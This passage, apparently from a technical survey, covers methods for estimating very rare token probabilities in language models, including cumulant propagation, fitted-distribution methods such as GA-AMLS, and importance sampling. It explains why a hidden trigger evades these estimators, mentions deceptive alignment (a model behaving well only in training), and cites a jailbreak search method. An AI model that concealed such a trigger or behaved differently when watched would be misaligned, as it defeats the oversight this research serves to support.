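Plain sampling ranked last because a single chance occurrence of the rare output puts the estimate far above the true probability, and squaring the errors gives these overestimates the most weight.

Gaussian extrapolation did about equally well whether the means and variances came from samples or from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from assuming a Gaussian shape. Adding a sampled third cumulant reduced the error, and cumulant propagation reduced it further.

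Third cumulants are hard to estimate precisely from samples. For Gaussian data with variance 1, the standard error with 5,695 samples is √(6/5,695), or about 0.03. At 5 standard deviations, an error of that size changes the corrected probability by about two-thirds of the Gaussian estimate. Cumulant propagation avoids this noise by calculating the third cumulant from the weights. It also includes some information about fourth cumulants, which the sampled version lacked, and this may explain part of its advantage.

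Wu and colleagues measured error by dividing the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability in each group, so an estimate of zero always scores 100%. An estimate that is 13 times too low scores 92%, and one that is 146 times too low scores 99%, so the penalty grows little as an underestimate gets worse. Some estimates could therefore have roughly the right order of magnitude even though Wu and colleagues report that no method does much better than zero for the smallest probabilities.

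The experiments show that cumulant propagation beats plain sampling and simple extrapolation, but they did not compare it with importance sampling or Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). They also used only one width, one depth and one threshold.

### What changes when weights are trained

Training can remove the averaging that makes higher cumulants small. If training put all of a unit's weight on one waiting time instead of spreading it over 100, the unit's third cumulant would be 2 and its fourth would be 6. These are 10 and 100 times the values in the original example, and widening the network would not reduce them.

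The important dependence can also lie entirely above order K. For example, five fair coin tosses, each recorded as +1 or −1, can be combined into 16 signals. Each signal is the first result multiplied by the product of a different subset of the other four, where the empty subset has product 1. Any three of the signals are independent, so everything the K = 3 algorithm tracks is the same as for 16 independent coin tosses. If all 16 signals were independent, the chance that they are all +1 would be 1 in 65,536. The true chance is 1 in 32, because they are all +1 exactly when all five tosses are +1. A network trained to detect this combination would respond about 2,000 times as often as one would estimate from the tracked cumulants.

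Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports this difficulty in a network with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights. When the output weights can take any values, the low-order cumulants may not be the largest, so the researchers did not expect cumulant propagation to work. They instead approximated the network with a polynomial and gave the estimator the polynomial's coefficients in advance. They had not yet found an efficient method that works in all cases for calculating the cumulants from these coefficients.

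This approach follows from a broader conjecture that the Center calls the matching sampling principle. Under this conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling in the same time, given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. The estimator must deduce its answer from that structure rather than generalise from sampled inputs.

The conjecture requires accurate answers on average over many randomly chosen questions, so a short explanation cannot succeed by simply listing the answers. But even if a suitable explanation exists, someone still has to find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a stronger version, in which a second algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in a comparable amount of time.

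The Center reports solving a problem similar to the calculation of a token's acceptance region. Its algorithm estimates the chance that a random direction satisfies a set of linear inequalities with random coefficients. However, the boundaries of an acceptance region come from trained weights and generally don't pass through the origin. The Center lists learned half-spaces among the cases it hasn't solved.

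### Attention and text inputs

Even a transformer with random weights would need a new activation step, because the Hermite formula covers only functions that act on each coordinate separately. This excludes attention and LayerNorm.

Text inputs are a further difficulty. We could calculate the cumulants of the benchmark's random tokens exactly, but many of the higher ones would be far from zero. In ordinary text, the tokens also depend on one another, and we usually have examples rather than a formula for the distribution. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists such real-world distributions as something ARC's estimators still need to handle.

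There would also be many more cumulants. For 32 tokens with 512 numbers each, there are about 730 billion distinct third cumulants, compared with 2.8 million in a perceptron layer of width 256. The factorized version avoids storing the whole table, but it only works if each layer's third cumulants can be written as a short list of products. Wu and colleagues show how to do this for perceptrons, but not for attention.

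## When does a fitted distribution match the true tail?

Activation extrapolation and moment propagation both replace the true distribution of activations with a simpler one. The simpler distribution can describe ordinary inputs very well and still misestimate the probability of rare ones by a large factor. In the two-ReLU example, a Gaussian with the exact mean and variance gave a probability about 1,200 times too low. Such errors can arise in several ways, and collecting more samples fixes few of them.

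### What the central limit theorem guarantees

A logit is a sum of 512 products, one for each coordinate of the pre-unembedding activation. The central limit theorem is the usual reason for expecting such a sum to be roughly Gaussian, and the Berry–Esseen theorem puts a number on "roughly". Suppose n independent terms X have the same distribution, with mean zero, variance one and a finite E|X|³. If S is their sum divided by √n, then for every threshold x

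|Pr(S > x) − Φ(−x)| ≤ C · E|X|³/√n,

where C is a constant smaller than ½.

For 512 terms, 1/√n is about 0.04. An absolute error of that order is tolerable for an event with probability 0.3, but for an event with probability 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 or more and still satisfy the bound. The bound shrinks slowly as n grows, and 1/√n falls to 10⁻⁷ only when n reaches 10¹⁴.

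The bound isn't especially pessimistic either. If each term is a fair coin toss worth +1 or −1, the sum of 512 of them is exactly zero 3.5% of the time. A Gaussian gives any single value a probability of zero, so its cumulative probability near the centre is off by about half of that, or 0.018.

Relative accuracy requires a different theorem, which Harald Cramér published in 1938. It needs a stronger condition, that E[exp(hX)] is finite for all h in some interval around zero. This means that the tails of each term fall at least exponentially. Under that condition, the ratio of Pr(S > x) to Φ(−x) approaches 1 as n grows, provided that x grows more slowly than n^(1/6). Further out, as long as x still grows more slowly than √n, the ratio is approximately

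exp(κ₃x³/(6√n) + …),

where κ₃ is the third cumulant of a single term and the omitted terms involve higher cumulants.

For 512 terms, n^(1/6) is 2.8, well below the Gaussian thresholds of 4.3 to 6 that correspond to the benchmark's probabilities. If the terms are symmetric, κ₃ is zero and the range extends to n^(1/4), or 4.8, which still covers only the more common targets.

The waiting times from the last section show the difference between absolute and relative accuracy. With 512 waiting times instead of 100, the Gaussian's absolute error is at most about 0.006. But the true tail probability is 1.4 times the Gaussian's at 3 standard deviations above the mean, and nearly five times the Gaussian's at 5 standard deviations (1.4 × 10⁻⁶ against 2.9 × 10⁻⁷).

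If the terms have heavy tails, Cramér's condition fails, and far enough into the tail the Gaussian underestimates the probability by an arbitrarily large factor, however many terms there are. For example, in a sum of 512 independent Student-t terms with 5 degrees of freedom, the probability that at least one term exceeds 6 standard deviations of the sum is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is 30 times the Gaussian probability that the sum itself exceeds 6 standard deviations.

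Both theorems also assume independent terms. The 512 coordinates of an activation all come from the same input, and the network's layers mix them many times, so neither theorem implies that a trained model's logits have Gaussian tails.

### Where QLD stops improving

QLD swaps two parts of each activation between samples. This requires the parts to be independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Wu and Hilton measured how much this hurts performance by running QLD with many more samples than its usual 65,536. Its performance improved at first, then levelled off below that of the importance sampling methods.

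They take this as evidence that the independence assumption is now QLD's main limitation. The other possible explanation was an uneven split of influence between the two parts, but that only adds noise to the estimates, which should vanish with enough samples. If they scored these runs in their usual way, after fitting an adjustment to the true probabilities, the adjustment would have corrected any error common to all the tokens, so the remaining error must have varied from token to token.

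Parulekar and Liu found that QLD usually overestimates, with the largest overestimates for the rarest tokens. One kind of dependence between an activation's component along QLD's chosen direction and its remainder would produce this pattern. The benchmark's "icl" inputs contain examples such as "C for crack", then end with a random letter and "for". Suppose an activation reaches far enough along the chosen direction only when the random letter is T, and has a suitable remainder only when the letter is H. If each happens on one input in 2,000, QLD estimates the target's probability as 1/2,000², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The true probability is zero because the letter can't be both T and H.

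Dependence can also make the estimate too low, when both parts tend to be extreme on the same inputs. The measured overestimates suggest that incompatible parts are more common on this benchmark, although nobody has traced the error for individual tokens.

### Outlier dimensions and heavy tails

Transformer activations are very uneven in size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every model examined so far has a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) describes these massive activations as large in absolute terms and sparse compared with the values around them.

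The size of massive activations does not by itself harm a Gaussian fit, because they sit at a single token position and barely change from one input to the next. A coordinate that equals 1,000 on every input adds 1,000 to the mean without affecting the tail. Massive activations may also be avoidable. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers, by replacing the standard optimizer.

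A coordinate that varies much more than the others from input to input is a more serious problem. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models needed hundreds of directions. When one or two terms dominate a sum, the central limit theorem gives almost no reason to expect a Gaussian, even if the sum has thousands of terms.

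*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that many modern language models also have outlier dimensions in the last layer, and that these dimensions serve to predict frequent words. The unembedding matrix converts large values in them into higher logits for common tokens, and the model can output another token only if the other dimensions outweigh this effect. In pythia-12b, most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers. A rare target's logit has to exceed those of the common tokens, so its probability depends on how these few dimensions behave on unusual inputs.

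Whitening makes the variances equal but doesn't change the shape of each tail. Parulekar and Liu checked its effect on activations they hadn't used for the fit. Whitening greatly reduced the differences in variance between coordinates, but they say this doesn't establish that the coordinates are independent or that they jointly follow a Student-t distribution.

Direct measurements of shape mostly point to tails heavier than a Gaussian's:

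- *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) plotted activations from Llama-3-8B. Those entering the attention and perceptron blocks looked roughly Gaussian, while those inside the blocks looked more like a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially. A Laplace variable exceeds its mean by 5 standard deviations with probability 4.2 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 1,500 times the Gaussian figure.
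- *Learning from Students* (2024) fitted Student-t distributions to the activations of three older models, OPT-1B, BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B. The average degrees of freedom were between 4.5 and 6.8.
- *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (2025) compared logits with a fitted Gaussian and found that the Gaussian missed their heavy tails. A Student-t was closer.

None of these results shows whether a fitted distribution is accurate at a probability of 10⁻⁷. *Learning from Students* judged its fits by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest absolute gap between two cumulative distributions. As with the Berry–Esseen bound, a fit can score very well on this measure and still have a badly wrong tail. Histograms that pool the logits of many tokens can have heavy tails even if each token's logit is Gaussian across inputs, because the tokens have different means and spreads.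 GLD, however, needs the distribution for one token at a time.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence about how sums of heavy-tailed coordinates behave. It projected activations of the protein model ESM3 onto random directions and measured tail weight by kurtosis, defined here as the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, which is zero for a Gaussian. The kurtosis of individual coordinates predicted the kurtosis of the projections with a correlation of 0.97. In heavy-tailed layers, the largest value in a sample could reach 8 or 9 standard deviations, whereas a Gaussian exceeds 8 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

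Adding hundreds of coordinates still left one of the heavy-tailed layers with a kurtosis of 1.11. If the coordinates were independent and equally important, the sum would have lost nearly all its kurtosis. Either a few coordinates dominated the sum, or many coordinates were extreme on the same inputs. Both are bad for a method that treats whitened coordinates as independent. The result may not carry over to text models, but the check takes little compute, since it needs only one pass over activations the method has already recorded.

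### Activations that no text produces

A fitted Gaussian covers all of activation space, but a model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many inputs, so it can produce only finitely many activations at a given position. A draw from the Gaussian almost surely matches none of them, because any finite set of points has probability zero. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Under mild assumptions about the network and its initial weights, a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt. The paper also reports a search for matching prompts in three widely used models, which found none.

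A fitted distribution can give every real activation a probability of zero and still produce a good estimate. The sum of 512 coin tosses can take only 513 values, and a fitted Gaussian gives each of them a probability of zero, yet it predicts fairly well how often the sum is more than one standard deviation above its mean. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether real activations fall in each region about as often as the fitted distribution predicts. For a rare token, the fitted distribution may assign some probability to the acceptance region even though no real activation falls there.

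Normalisation causes one systematic mismatch between the fitted and true distributions. LayerNorm puts every real activation on an ellipsoid, but samples from a Gaussian almost never lie on it, and neither do most of QLD's recombined activations. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) explains that rescaling places the recentred activations on a sphere, which is then stretched by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler version that skips the recentring. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that in d dimensions its outputs also lie on an ellipsoid, whose half-widths are √d times the absolute values of the gains.

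How much this matters depends on how many directions share the variance. If the activations were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, with variance one in each direction, the chance of reaching 5 in a given direction would be about 25% below the Gaussian figure, a small error for this benchmark. With only 20 dimensions, the radius would be √20, or 4.47, so no activation could reach 5, but the Gaussian would still give a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

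Larger models respond differently to samples from a fitted distribution than to real activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) drew Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance as real activations from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They inserted the samples into the middle of each model and measured how much the next layers changed the length of the activation vectors. Real activations usually grew a little, while the synthetic ones often shrank.

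At the layers where the contrast was greatest, this number alone was nearly enough to tell real activations from Gaussian ones. Given a random activation of each kind, it ranked the two correctly with probability 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. Finlayson and colleagues also made synthetic activations by shuffling each coordinate separately between real ones, and these were even easier to detect. They did not test QLD's recombination, which is a much gentler form of shuffling because it swaps only one whitened direction.

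These experiments bear most directly on moment propagation, which replaces the activations of every hidden layer with a matching Gaussian. They show that later layers can react to information that a mean and covariance leave out, but not how much this changes a tail probability. There is also a hint that the resulting error may fade, because the growth of the synthetic activations became more like that of real activations as they passed through more layers. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction.

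### A trigger that leaves almost no trace

The hardest case for a fitted distribution is a behaviour that depends on something absent from all the sampled inputs, like the rare pattern behind GLD's earlier error. Suppose a model contains a hidden trigger that occurs in one input in 10 million and adds 50 to the target token's logit. On other inputs, the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit is Gaussian with mean −30 and standard deviation 3. Without the trigger, the target has the highest logit only if the gap is at least 10 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. With the trigger, the target practically always has the highest logit, so its true probability is 10⁻⁷.

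A sample of 65,536 inputs contains no trigger 99.3% of the time. In that case, the recorded activations are the same as those of an otherwise identical model without the trigger, so no method that uses only those activations can distinguish the two models. GLD without calibration would estimate a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, which is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁶.

Fitting a heavier-tailed distribution raises the estimate but doesn't reveal whether the model has the trigger. A Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance would give about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for either model, which is 250 times too high for the model with the trigger and far too high for the model without it.

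Exact moments would not help much either, even if we could calculate them from the weights. The trigger raises the logit's mean by 10⁻⁷ × 50 = 0.000005 and its variance by about

10⁻⁷ × 50² = 0.00025.

The variance of the gap would rise from 9 to 9.00025, and the Gaussian estimate would increase by about 0.1%. The trigger has more effect on higher moments, because they raise the deviation of 50 to a higher power. The table gives the average of (gap − mean)ᵏ in units of the standard deviation:

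| Moment k | Without the trigger | Added by the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 105 | 660 |

For the trigger to stand out, an estimator would have to track the sixth or eighth moment, but the largest experiments with cumulant propagation stop at order 4. The estimator would also need those moments to be accurate in a trained transformer, and no existing method can do this.

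Triggers like this are one reason to study the problem. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give at least a small probability to every input the model might later receive, and then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. The clue that changes the model's behaviour could be extremely rare under such a distribution.

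### GA-AMLS: a heavier tail in easier steps

Parulekar and Liu's Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) addresses two of these problems, thin tails and the surface that LayerNorm imposes. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations, then estimates the probability that a sample from it produces the target token. Because that probability is tiny, GA-AMLS approaches the region that produces the token through a series of thresholds instead of relying on direct samples to land there.

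The procedure for one target token is:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D, record each activation just before the final LayerNorm, and whiten them.
2. Treat the 512 whitened coordinates as independent Student-t variables with 5 degrees of freedom. The product of their densities, π, is called the prior.
3. Start with a population of 2,000 whitened activations from the sample. Score each one by undoing the whitening, applying LayerNorm and the unembedding matrix, and subtracting the highest other logit from the target's logit.
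4. Set a threshold at the score that the top 40% of the population reach, or at zero if that score is above zero. Record the share of the population at or above the threshold.
5. Discard the activations below the threshold and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
6. Move every activation 900 times at random in a way that follows the prior but never crosses below the threshold.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with the new population until the threshold is zero, and multiply the recorded shares together.

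The last step works because a small probability is a product of larger conditional ones. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 and no threshold at the start,

Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

For example, 17 shares of 0.4 and one of 0.58 multiply to a probability of about 10⁻⁷. An estimate of a 0.4 share from 2,000 independent draws has a relative error of less than 3%, and 18 such errors combine to about 12%. Plain sampling would need around 700 million runs for the same precision.

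GA-AMLS builds on an older splitting algorithm from work on rare events in physics and particle simulation. Webb and colleagues applied that algorithm to image classifiers in 2019 by moving through the space of images. Text can't be changed in small steps because tokens are discrete, so GA-AMLS moves through activations, which are vectors of real numbers and can vary continuously.

### How the moves work

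Copying survivors creates duplicates, and the moves in step 6 spread them out again. Each move starts from the current activation u and proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is a small step size and ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The middle term is the gradient of the log prior, and it pulls the activation back towards typical values. This is the "gradient" in the method's name. It takes no account of the target token, so the thresholds alone drive the population towards the acceptance region.

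The choice of distribution determines how strongly the prior pulls each coordinate toward zero. For coordinate j, the Student-t prior gives a gradient of −6u_j/(5 + u_j²), while a Gaussian prior gives −u_j. At u_j = 5, the pull has strength 1 under the Student-t and 5 under the Gaussian. The Student-t pull weakens once |u_j| exceeds √5, while the Gaussian pull keeps growing, so a coordinate can stay at an extreme value much more easily under the Student-t.

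If the proposed activation scores below the current threshold, the algorithm rejects it and the activation stays where it is. Otherwise it accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, π(u′)q(u | u′) / (π(u)q(u′ | u))),

where q(u′ | u) is the density of proposing u′ from u. This rule, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, ensures that after enough moves the population follows the prior restricted to scores above the threshold. During the first 126 moves at each threshold, the algorithm adjusts h so that it accepts about 57% of proposals, which theory recommends for many dimensions. It then keeps h fixed.

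In the ideal case, the product of shares is right on average for the fitted prior. LayerNorm is part of the score, so every synthetic activation is on the correct surface before it reaches the unembedding matrix. But Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that the prior still assumes independent coordinates. They argue that GA-AMLS at least makes this assumption explicit, so a user can replace it with a better one.

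### How thick should the tail be?

To test how much the prior matters, Parulekar and Liu varied its degrees of freedom on the two-layer model. They used 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions: hexadecimal characters ("hex"), Python tokens ending with a colon ("colon") and English words ("english"). For each setting, they counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low.

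The prior made a very large difference on "hex", the hardest of the three. The first two columns of the table come from the paper. The other two are calculated here, assuming each coordinate has a scale of 1, as in the paper's description of the algorithm. A Student-t with scale 1 has a variance above 1, so lowering the degrees of freedom both widens the prior and thickens its tails.

| Degrees of freedom | "hex" estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Standard deviation of each coordinate | Approximate chance of reaching 5 along a direction spread evenly over all coordinates |
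|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 0% | 1.73 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 8% | 1.29 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 50% | 1.12 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

Parulekar and Liu conclude that heavy tails are essential for reaching the rare regions, but the last column suggests that the larger variance also matters. When a direction mixes hundreds of independent coordinates, little of their individual tail shape remains, by the central limit theorem, and the larger variance accounts for most of the increase. A Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1.29 might therefore have done about as well as the Student-t on some tokens. A test that held the variance at one would separate the two effects.

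Another prior tested also has 5 degrees of freedom, but its coordinates share a joint tail. Instead of drawing each coordinate separately, it draws a Gaussian vector and multiplies all 512 coordinates by the same random factor, so on some draws every coordinate is large at once. Mixing coordinates therefore no longer averages out the tail, and the chance of reaching 5 in any given direction is about 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁵. LayerNorm cancels part of the shared scaling, so the effect on the output is smaller than these figures imply.

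On "hex", this prior reduced the share of very low estimates from 8% to 0%, as we would expect if real activations have many coordinates that are extreme on the same inputs. But with 12 tokens, that is a difference of one token, and 0 out of 12 is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%.

On "colon" and "english", neither change made much difference. Five degrees of freedom is therefore a compromise reached by tuning, and the best value depends on the inputs. Parulekar and Liu chose the Student-t by testing on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, where plain sampling can still provide the ground truth. Matching configurations with a Gaussian prior had a median loss about five times higher. A user could repeat this tuning for a new model, but would have to assume that a prior that works at a probability of 10⁻⁴ also works at 10⁻⁸.

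### Why the fit is the likelier culprit

GA-AMLS can also fail because its moves don't explore enough. If the 2,000 activations remain close copies of a few survivors, the recorded shares will be wrong even with a perfect prior. Parulekar and Liu give several reasons for attributing the failure to the prior.

Acceptance rates stayed close to the intended 57%, even in runs whose final estimates were far too low. Tiny steps that barely change the activation could also produce a high acceptance rate, so the researchers measured how long an activation's score stays correlated with its earlier values. This correlation time was about 9 to 13 moves in the runs they show, so 900 moves per threshold give each activation roughly 70 to 100 effectively independent scores.

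Repeated runs also agreed with one another. For a typical token, five separate runs differed by no more than about 25%, while the errors we care about are factors of 1,000. If the runs had randomly failed to explore, they would probably have produced different answers each time.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments with the prior. Changing only the fitted distribution, with the same number of moves, reduced the failure rate on "hex" from 92% to about zero. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the prior also affects the moves, and all the activations could miss the same isolated region while their scores looked normal. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their measurements as a check for obvious problems.

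A better prior would still not reveal the hidden trigger. If earlier layers detect the trigger, models with and without it can have the same final LayerNorm and unembedding matrix. The 65,536 activations that determine the prior would almost certainly be the same too. GA-AMLS would then give both models the same estimate, apart from random error, even though one outputs the target 10¹⁶ times as often as the other.

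## How do these methods compare with importance sampling?

Importance sampling performed better than the other methods in the first comparison on trained language models, in 2024, but far worse in the second, in 2026. Both comparisons used the same models and input distributions. The results differ mostly because the researchers scored the estimates differently, especially estimates of zero.

### The shared benchmark

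Wu and Hilton published their benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. It uses three transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. It pairs each model with eight input distributions ("hex", "camel", "colon", "if", "caps", "english", "spanish" and "icl"), giving 24 cases. An input from "caps", for example, starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues with random capital letters and punctuation.

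Each case has up to 256 target tokens, drawn at random from those in the benchmark's probability range. A few cases have fewer than 256 tokens in that range. The counts Parulekar and Liu report add up to 2,048 targets for the one-layer model, 1,951 for the two-layer model and 1,927 for the four-layer model.

The importance sampling methods use about 2¹⁶ new model runs for each target, while Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) and Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) use about 2¹⁶ runs in total for each case.

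### ITGIS: changing the odds of each token

Importance sampling needs a distribution Q under which the target token is common. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds Q by changing the odds of each input token separately. If D_i(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the new probability is proportional to

D_i(x) · exp(s_i(x)/T).

The score s_i(x) estimates how much the target's logit would rise if token x were at position i, using a linear approximation based on the logit's gradient. The temperature T controls how strongly Q concentrates on tokens with high scores.

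Suppose that putting "a" at one position of a hexadecimal string adds 2 to the target's logit and the other 15 characters add nothing. The probability of "a" at that position then rises from 6% to 33% with T = 1, and to 78% with T = 0.5. Alignment Research Center notes that this formula maximises the average score minus T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from D, so a larger T keeps Q closer to D.

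The scores are averages over inputs drawn from Q, but Q depends on the scores, so ITGIS has to alternate between estimating the scores and updating Q.

ITGIS can't represent a trigger that depends on how tokens combine. Suppose a model outputs the target when the last eight characters of a hexadecimal string are a block of four repeated twice. This has a probability of 1/16⁴, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. On average, no character at any position makes the target more likely than another, so the scores give no reason to change the odds. If chance fluctuations pushed Q towards one of these strings, ITGIS would produce the target often, but its weights would account for only that string. The estimate would be 1/16⁸, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 65,536 times too low.

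Importance sampling typically fails this way. Nearly every run gives an estimate that is far too low, but the estimates are right on average over many runs because, on rare occasions, Q produces one of the other triggering strings, which has an enormous weight.

### MHIS: walking through whole inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the input as a whole, which lets Q favour combinations of tokens. Its distribution is

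Q(x) = D(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T)/Z,

where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can list all the inputs to calculate Z, so MHIS can't draw from Q directly. Instead it takes a random walk that visits each input about as often as Q prescribes. Each step works as follows:

1. Pick a random position in the current input.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement at that position would change the target's logit.
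3. Draw a replacement, favouring those with high estimates.
4. Accept or reject the new input with the Metropolis–Hastings correction, which is the rule GA-AMLS uses for its moves through activation space.

The correction depends only on ratios of Q, so Z cancels. The final weights D(x)/Q(x) involve Z, but they must average to one under Q, so Z can be estimated from the walk.

Wu and Hilton adapted steps 1 to 3 from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. MHIS uses the search to estimate a probability. Every hit is also a real input that somebody can inspect, unlike a hit in activation space.

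Both methods favor inputs with a high target logit, but that logit can be high without being the highest. Both are also fairly simple, and the Alignment Research Center says more advanced samplers, such as Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better. Its researchers did not implement them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. Newer samplers, including the weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues and the importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, estimate the probability of an output from a fixed prompt, so their results aren't comparable with these.

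### Itakura–Saito loss

Ordinary squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero when the true probability is so small. Wu and Hilton therefore used Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability q to the estimate p:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. A tenfold overestimate costs 1.40 and a tenfold underestimate costs 6.70. The gap widens with the size of the error: being 1,000 times too high costs 5.9, and being 1,000 times too low costs 992. An estimate of zero costs infinity. (The Alignment Research Center's plain-language account swaps the two probabilities in this formula, which would reverse the asymmetry.)

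Despite the asymmetry, the loss is a proper scoring rule, so someone unsure of the answer minimises their expected loss by reporting the average of what they believe. Suppose a token's probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Reporting the average, 5 × 10⁻⁶, minimises the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Reporting 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower, minimises the expected squared error on a log scale. A method with large random errors therefore scores better under Itakura–Saito loss if its estimates are shifted upward.

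### The 2024 results

The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions. The first row shows the loss from assigning every token in a case the same, well-chosen probability.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

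An importance sampling method had the lowest loss in 23 of the 24 cases, and QLD had the lowest in the other. QLD fell further behind in deeper models. It achieved about 70% of the best method's improvement over the constant on the one-layer model, but only 40% on the four-layer model.

ITGIS did better on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger ones. The Alignment Research Center attributes this to larger models being harder to approximate with linear functions and responding more to combinations of tokens. The scores also varied a lot between input distributions, and Hilton suggested this was because some distributions are much harder than others.

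None of these scores is very good in absolute terms. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale with no remaining overall bias, a loss of L corresponds to a typical error factor of exp(√(2L)). By this rough estimate, ITGIS was typically off by a factor of 5 on the one-layer model, QLD by a factor of 8 on the four-layer model, and the constant by a factor of 10.

### What recalibration did to the scores

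All these scores describe adjusted estimates. ITGIS, MHIS and QLD often enough returned zero that at least some of their average losses would have been infinite, so Wu and Hilton first replaced each estimate x with

axᶜ + b.

The researchers fitted the constants a, b and c separately for each method in each case, to minimise the loss against the true probabilities. GLD used its own formula, also with fitted constants. To limit overfitting, they used leave-one-out cross-validation, scoring each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. The constants still depended on up to 255 true probabilities.

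The constant b replaces every zero with a sensible small number. The constant a removes any error common to all the tokens, and c can correct an error that grows steadily with rarity. The remaining error mostly measures how well a method separates rarer tokens from more common ones.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Method A estimates two tokens' probabilities exactly but finds no hits for two rarer ones. Method B always returns a nonzero estimate, but its estimates are too high by a factor of either 3 or 100.

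| True probability | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Average loss, raw | infinite | 2.02 |
| Average loss, recalibrated | 0.28 | 1.09 |

The recalibration adds 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ to all of A's estimates, which barely changes the two correct ones and brings the estimates of zero close to the true values. It divides B's estimates by about 6, but no single factor can correct both a 3-fold and a 100-fold error. Method A resembles importance sampling, and method B resembles QLD.

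### Scoring the raw estimates

Parulekar and Liu dropped the recalibration. To do so they needed a loss that stays finite at zero, and they introduced Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

q^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p.

The integral adds up a cost for every probability t between the truth and the estimate. The cost grows with the distance from the truth, and for a positive α it's higher at small values of t. The three adjustable constants have different purposes:

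- α sets how much worse underestimates are. At 1.5, an estimate m times too high costs about the same as one m times too low. At 2, the formula becomes Itakura–Saito loss when ε is zero.
- ε keeps the cost of a zero finite.
- γ gives rarer tokens extra weight. At γ = 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much for a token that is ten times rarer. At γ = 0, rarity makes almost no difference.

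With α = 1.5 and the other two constants at zero, an estimate that is too high or too low by a factor of m has a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4. The loss is 3.0 for a factor of 10, 16 for 100 and 59 for 1,000.

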